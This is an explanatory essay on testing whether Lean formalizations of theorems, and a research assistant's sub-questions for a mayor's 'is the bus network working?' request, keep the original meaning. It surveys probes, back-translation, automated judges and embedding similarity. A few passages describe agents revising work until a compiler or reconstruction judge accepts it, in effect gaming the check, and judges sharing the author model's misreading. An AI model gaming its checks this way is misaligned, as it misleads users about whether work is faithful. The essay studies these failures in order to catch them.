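According to the extreme-value theorem, every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The interval from 0 to 1, with both endpoints included, is a typical compact set. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three ways of writing the theorem in Lean, a widely used formal language. In simplified notation, with $K$ as the set and $f$ as a function continuous on it, they are:

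| Version | Conditions on $K$ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A | compact, not empty | there is an $x$ in $K$ such that, for every $y$ in $K$, $f(y) \le f(x)$ |
| B | compact | same as A |
| C | compact, not empty | for every $y$ in $K$, there is an $x$ in $K$ such that $f(y) \le f(x)$ |

All three versions *compile*, meaning Lean accepts them as properly formed, but only A is the extreme-value theorem. B drops the hypothesis that $K$ is nonempty. The empty set is compact and has no point where a function could reach a maximum, so B is false. The English sentence doesn't mention this hypothesis either, because mathematicians take it for granted. C is true but trivial, since $x$ can be $y$ itself. It is harder to detect than B, because a program that tries to prove each translation will fail on B and succeed on C.

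In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found at least one change of meaning in 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis.

Benchmarks contain such errors too. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked a popular set of 488 competition problems, each written in both English and Lean. The two versions differed for more than half of the problems. Sixteen were impossible to prove as written, and many of the Lean versions were easier than the originals. The researchers corrected over 300 Lean statements. The errors had hidden how badly separate systems worked together. A translation model with a reported accuracy of about 97% and a theorem prover that solved 70.8% of the Lean problems together solved 34.8% of the English problems, compared with the 69% or so expected from their separate scores.

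### From 87.2% to 57.7%

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often translations that compile fail to keep the original meaning. They had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. The agent could search Lean's library and use Lean's error messages to repair its work. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but they compiled and also passed a test of meaning for only 57.7%. To pass, a translation needed a grade of at least 9 out of 10 from both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

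Three people then reviewed all 67 translations that had compiled but failed the test of meaning. By majority vote, they judged 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful, so about 24 of the 29.5 points between the two percentages were real errors. An expert checked a random sample of 70 accepted translations and confirmed 67, so the two judges rarely accepted a bad translation.

Some of the errors were hard even for people to see. One statement was that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. The textbook excluded matrices that have no inverse without saying so. Lean's library defines the inverse of such a matrix as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity. The translation was therefore false, but one reviewer gave it 10 out of 10. The other two gave it 5 and 2.

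Access to error messages widened the gap. On average, it raised the share of translations that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but the share that passed both tests by only 27.2. An agent that keeps revising a statement until Lean accepts it can easily change its meaning. A research agent probably runs the same risk when it rewords a sub-question until a search finds something.

Newer models make far fewer of these errors. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% for each model, compared with 21% when GPT-5.2 itself translated without tools. It rejected 54 of the newer models' compiling translations, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found the translation at fault in only 4 of those cases. In most of the others, GPT-5.2 had misjudged a faithful translation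 or the textbook statement was defective. However, Opus was partly checking its own work, the two reviewers had missed about one error in six in an earlier trial, and they didn't check the accepted translations.

A simple formula explains why a better translator makes the judge's rejections less informative. Let $e$ be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, $m$ the share of unfaithful ones that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of faithful ones that it rejects. Then the share of rejections that are real errors is

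$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}.$$

If $m$ and $f$ are both 10%, 79% of rejections catch real errors when the translator is wrong 30% of the time, but only 8% do when it is wrong 1% of the time. The same will apply to tests of research plans. Once an assistant rarely misreads requests, most warnings will be false alarms, and automatically rewriting every flagged plan could do more harm than good.

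### Looking for good figures and a bad outcome

Ordinary questions like the mayor's can't be compiled, so tests for them depend more on judgment. One test is to assume that every sub-answer is favourable and look for a situation in which the answer to the original question is still bad. If there is one, the sub-questions don't cover the original question, so the assistant adds a sub-question that would reveal the problem and searches again.

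In the mayor's case, the assistant starts with only the word "working". It can take each statistic and look for a way it could improve that the mayor wouldn't want. This leads to something like City B, where the estate's buses moved to the centre. The assistant then tells the mayor, "All four figures could improve even if an outlying estate lost its direct bus. Would you still say the network was working?" The mayor says no and gives jobs at the business park as the reason.

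The assistant adds a sub-question asking whether a bus arrives before eight. The next search finds a city where that bus exists but costs €4, so the assistant adds another about the fare. A third search finds nothing, and the assistant can drop the four original statistics.

The search should also cover cases where the figures are bad but the outcome is good. For example, boardings might fall because a college closed, while everyone on the estate still gets to work on time.

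Mohammad and Sheikh tested a mathematical version of this search. Their system writes *probes*, statements that should follow from the original theorem but not from a likely mistranslation, or the reverse. For example, a function that is continuous on a closed interval also has the stronger property of uniform continuity there. When a translation dropped the word "closed", the system exposed the error with the function $1/x$ between 0 and 1, which is continuous but not uniformly continuous. Checking in only one direction lowered the system's F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, from 0.91 to 0.80.

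The table shows how many errors each method caught when it wrongly rejected about 3% of faithful translations.

| Method | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| See whether the translation compiles | 11.4% |
| Compare its wording with a correct translation | 30.1% |
| Try to prove it | 41.2% |
| Translate it back into English and compare | 58.9% |
| Ask a language model whether it is faithful | 63.3% |
| Use probes | 89.6% |

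This comparison favours the probes, because the researchers planted the errors by rule and designed the probes to find those kinds of errors. But the probes also did well on translations by a real model. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the probes' agreement with experts was 0.77, and the language-model judge's agreement with experts was 0.58. Agreement between two experts was 0.81.

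Failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence than it seems. If each probe independently has a chance $\alpha$ of exposing an error, $k$ probes all miss it with probability $(1-\alpha)^k$. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate $\alpha$ at 0.31 for one kind of error, confusion between types of mathematical object. Eight independent probes should miss about 5% of such errors, but the system missed 34% with a budget of 32 probes per statement. Perhaps the probes tended to miss the same errors, or Lean couldn't settle enough of them in the time allowed.

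The system missed one error that its inventors also didn't recognize. The original theorem said that if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same place. The translation was about monoids, which are like groups but may lack inverses. The probes found no difference, and Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a matter of convention. But the theorem is false for monoids. For example, one structure-preserving map sends each pair of whole numbers from zero upwards to its sum. Only $(0,0)$ has the sum 0, but $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both have the sum 1.

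### Reconstructing the question without seeing it

Another test is to show the sub-questions to someone who hasn't seen the request and ask what the asker wanted to know. The audit *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes a careful way to do this for mathematics. One model sees only the Lean code and translates it back into English. A judge then decides whether the back-translation and the original statement imply each other. If the back-translation doesn't imply the original, the failure is serious, because something is missing or different. If only the reverse implication fails, the Lean version is stronger than necessary, which the audit accepts.

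For a research plan, the corresponding checks are whether a complete answer to the reconstructed question would answer the original, and whether the reverse is true. Suppose a colleague sees the mayor's four statistics and writes, "Is the city running its new bus network efficiently, and are passengers satisfied?" This reconstruction fails because the answer could be yes while people on the estate have no way to get to work. Given the sub-questions about the early bus and its fare instead, the colleague would write something like, "Can people on this estate commute cheaply to the business park?" That is much closer to what the mayor meant, though it leaves out the eight o'clock start.

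The assistant usually has only the typed request to compare with the reconstructed question. If the request is "Is the new bus network working?" and the reconstruction is "Is the city running its new bus network efficiently, and are passengers satisfied?", the two look like a good match, so the plan passes. This test can detect whether the plan departs from the request, but not whether the request left out something the user needed. The problem is worse for vague requests because they are compatible with so many reconstructions.

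Translating back can also hide errors. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an incorrect formal statement can appear consistent with its source after back-translation. The translator may hide a mistake by writing what the author probably meant. Similarly, a colleague who reads four narrow statistics may sum them up as "how well the network is working", which restores the breadth that the plan lost.

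Ospanov and colleagues report that an automated judge that relied on back-translation passed 97.5% of one model's translations of miniF2F's test problems, while people passed only 62.7%. The model had up to 128 attempts at each problem, which probably explains much of the difference, because each attempt was another chance to produce a wrong translation that the judge would pass. With one attempt, the judge passed 49.6% and people passed 55.3%, so the judge was slightly too strict. An assistant that rewrites its plan until it passes a reconstruction test could unintentionally exploit the test in the same way.

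*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) also translates the English back into formal language and uses software to check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This avoids relying on a judge's opinion about two English sentences. However, if the first translation is wrong and the English describes it accurately, translating it back produces the same wrong version. If someone split "Did boardings, punctuality, cost and complaints improve?" into sub-questions, they would get the mayor's four statistics again, and the two plans would match. Agreement therefore doesn't prove that the first translation kept the original meaning. A mismatch is more informative, because at least one step must have changed the meaning.

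In other comparisons, round trips have had mixed results. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a test on hand-labelled Lean statements in which a round trip had an F1 score of 0.65 and a rival check scored 0.85. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) used a related check on ordinary factual questions that require several lookups. Each time the system split a question in two, a model checked whether the parts preserved the question's intent and repaired them if not, which happened in 14.8–18.8% of cases. Unlike in a blind reconstruction, the model could see the original question while checking. On one benchmark, removing the check lowered the score from 57.2 to 56.5 overall, and from 39.2 to 38.2 on questions that needed four steps. The small effect suggests that many bad splits did little damage to these questions, which had definite answers.

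### Comparing plans made separately

An assistant can also ask several people or models to split the request independently. If only one plan includes a question about who lost a bus service, somebody should find out whether that question matters. The plans can also show that the request is ambiguous, for example if half of them compare the bus network with last year's and half with another city's.

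Different plans can represent the same question. In *DRIFT* (2025), three language models split the same mathematical statements into an average of 5.06 to 6.27 parts, depending on the model. Two plans can both cover the original question without sharing any sub-questions, so the useful comparison is whether answering one plan's sub-questions would also answer the other's. In mathematics, software can sometimes check this. Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations of the same statements and proved 113 equivalent, including 67 that used different formal expressions.

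Separate attempts make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues ran their agent with eight combinations of tools. The best combination produced accepted translations of 58.1% of the statements, but at least one of the eight succeeded on 77.1%, and all eight failed on the remaining 22.9%. Running several combinations helps only if someone can tell which attempt is right.

With one split per question, Kim and colleagues' system gave exactly the right answer 37.4% of the time on a difficult benchmark. With three splits and a vote on the answer, it reached 39.0% at 2.6 times the cost. The system didn't compare the plans, so the small gain doesn't show how well comparison would detect a missing sub-question. Voting would be a poor way to choose the mayor's sub-questions, because if four out of five plans list the usual transport statistics, they would outvote the one that includes a question about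 the estate.

### Measuring similarity

Calculating how similar the sub-questions are to the request takes much less work. One method is to count what share of the sub-questions' content words appear in the request. *Resource-Friendly Dynamic Enhancement Chain for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Ji, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of splitting "When was the founder of craigslist born?" into who the founder was and when that person was born. All the content words in those two parts come from the original question. A low share can mean that the model has added a person or place that the request doesn't mention.

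Word overlap is a poor test when the asker's words don't express what they need. Here are two possible sub-questions for "Is the new bus network working?", with small words such as "is" and "the" left out of the comparison.

| Sub-question | Content words found in the request |
|---|---|
| Is the new bus network working to its timetable? | 4 of 5 |
| Can people on the estate reach the business park by eight? | 0 of 6 |

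The first looks faithful and misses the point, while the second looks unrelated and is close to what the mayor wants to know.

A more sophisticated measure uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with related meanings usually have similar lists. The standard comparison between lists $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity,

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

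which is close to 1 when the lists point in nearly the same direction. This can recognize that "passengers" and "riders" are related, but it can also give a high score to texts that differ in one crucial word. A question about the Earl of Eglinton's maternal grandmother is very similar to one about his paternal grandmother, and has a different answer.

*INVAR-Agri* (2026) reviews evidence on translating a text into another language and back. It reports that measures of meaning agreed well with human ratings when researchers compared whole translation systems, but only weakly for single sentences. BLEU, a measure based on overlapping words, did worse, and its scores for the round trip barely correlated with its scores for the first translation. A developer might therefore use embedding similarity to compare two assistants over thousands of requests, but it is poor evidence about one mayor's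 plan.

### Showing the asker a sample answer

People may find it hard to judge a list of sub-questions but easy to judge the answer it would produce. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) applies this idea to database queries. People who can't read code see a request, such as finding the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog, along with an invented table of students and the outputs of several candidate programs. They then choose the correct output. The system picks tables that are small enough to check by eye and for which the programs give different outputs.

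For the mayor, the assistant can compare a plan based on the four statistics with one based on access to jobs. It invents a city where the centre gained buses and the estate lost its direct bus, then writes the report each plan would produce. The first begins, "The network is working. Boardings, punctuality, cost and complaints have all improved." The second begins, "People on the estate can no longer reach the business park by eight." The mayor chooses the second without having to define "working". In a second invented city, there is an early bus but it costs €4, and the mayor's reaction shows whether the fare matters.

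If each example rules out half of the remaining readings, three examples are enough to choose among eight. But the method can choose only among readings the assistant has thought of, so the assistant should also ask, "What would you still want to know after reading this?" It must also clearly label the figures in the examples as invented, or the mayor may later remember a 9% rise in boardings as real.

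Several systems for writing formal specifications show users parts of the translation, or examples that distinguish one interpretation from another. *claimcheck* notes that their developers report the performance of the whole system, so it is unclear how much the examples help. Evidence from ordinary translation is mixed. *INVAR-Agri* cites a study of 52 users in which seeing a back-translation increased their confidence without improving their translations. In another study, back-translation helped physicians catch a critical error in a high-risk medication instruction more often than an automatic estimate of quality did. As in the first study, a fluent summary of the wrong plan could reassure a mayor. An example chosen to show where two plans differ is less likely to do this, because the mayor has to choose between them.

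### Tracing each sub-question to the request

In the last test, the assistant labels each sub-question with the phrase in the request that it comes from, or the assumption that justifies it. It then checks that every phrase in the request has led to something in the plan. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a similar two-way check for statements about computer programs, matching each clause of the English to the formal version and vice versa.

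Tracing is good at finding invented details. In the mayor's plan, the assistant has to list the 85% and the five minutes in the punctuality question as assumptions. It also finds words that the plan doesn't account for. "New" suggests a comparison with the old network, but the punctuality question covers only the present.

This test can't detect a need that the request never mentions. It is also unreliable for vague words, since the assistant can trace all four statistics to "working". One remedy is for the assistant to write down what it assumes the word means. A mayor who reads "Assumption: 'working' means popular, punctual, cheap to run and free of complaints" can then reject that specific definition.

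When the original is precise, comparing it with its parts finds few serious problems. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking veterinary answers, examined 120 passages that a model had split into separate claims. It found problems in 11, including five slight changes of meaning, but no omissions. Unlike the mayor's request, those passages stated everything the claims had to preserve.

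### When the tester shares the misreading

An assistant can run most of these tests by itself, and developers will be tempted to use the same model that wrote the sub-questions. That model can catch its own slips. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 ran the translating agent and also served as a judge, and it rejected 64 of the agent's translations that had compiled. The human reviewers agreed with most of the rejections. The judge was given the textbook statement, so it could notice when a translation left out a condition.

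A misreading is harder for the same model to catch. Suppose it takes "working" to mean "efficient" and writes four sub-questions about efficiency. It then looks for situations in which the network is inefficient despite good figures, accepts a reconstructed question about efficiency as a match for the request, and traces every sub-question to "working". The plan passes because the model checks it using the same misreading. Starting a new conversation removes the plan from the model's context, but the model still has the tendencies that led to it.

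Using a different model as the judge helps, but less than one might hope. Across all the systems that both models judged in Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Most of those translations were probably faithful, but the researchers warn that the agreement isn't independent confirmation, because different language models make correlated errors. Automatic judges can also become less reliable on unfamiliar material. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested a small judge that assessed 84.4% of translations correctly on an established benchmark but only 56.0% on statements from graduate textbooks, where random guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5.2 did best on the textbook statements, at 80.0%.

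A tester is most useful if they know something the author of the plan didn't. A resident of the estate who saw the four statistics might quickly ask about the early bus, while a second model could spend a long time improving the punctuality question. If the mayor has time for only one test, the assistant should probably show the mayor the report it would write about a city where the estate lost its bus, and ask whether that report would be acceptable.
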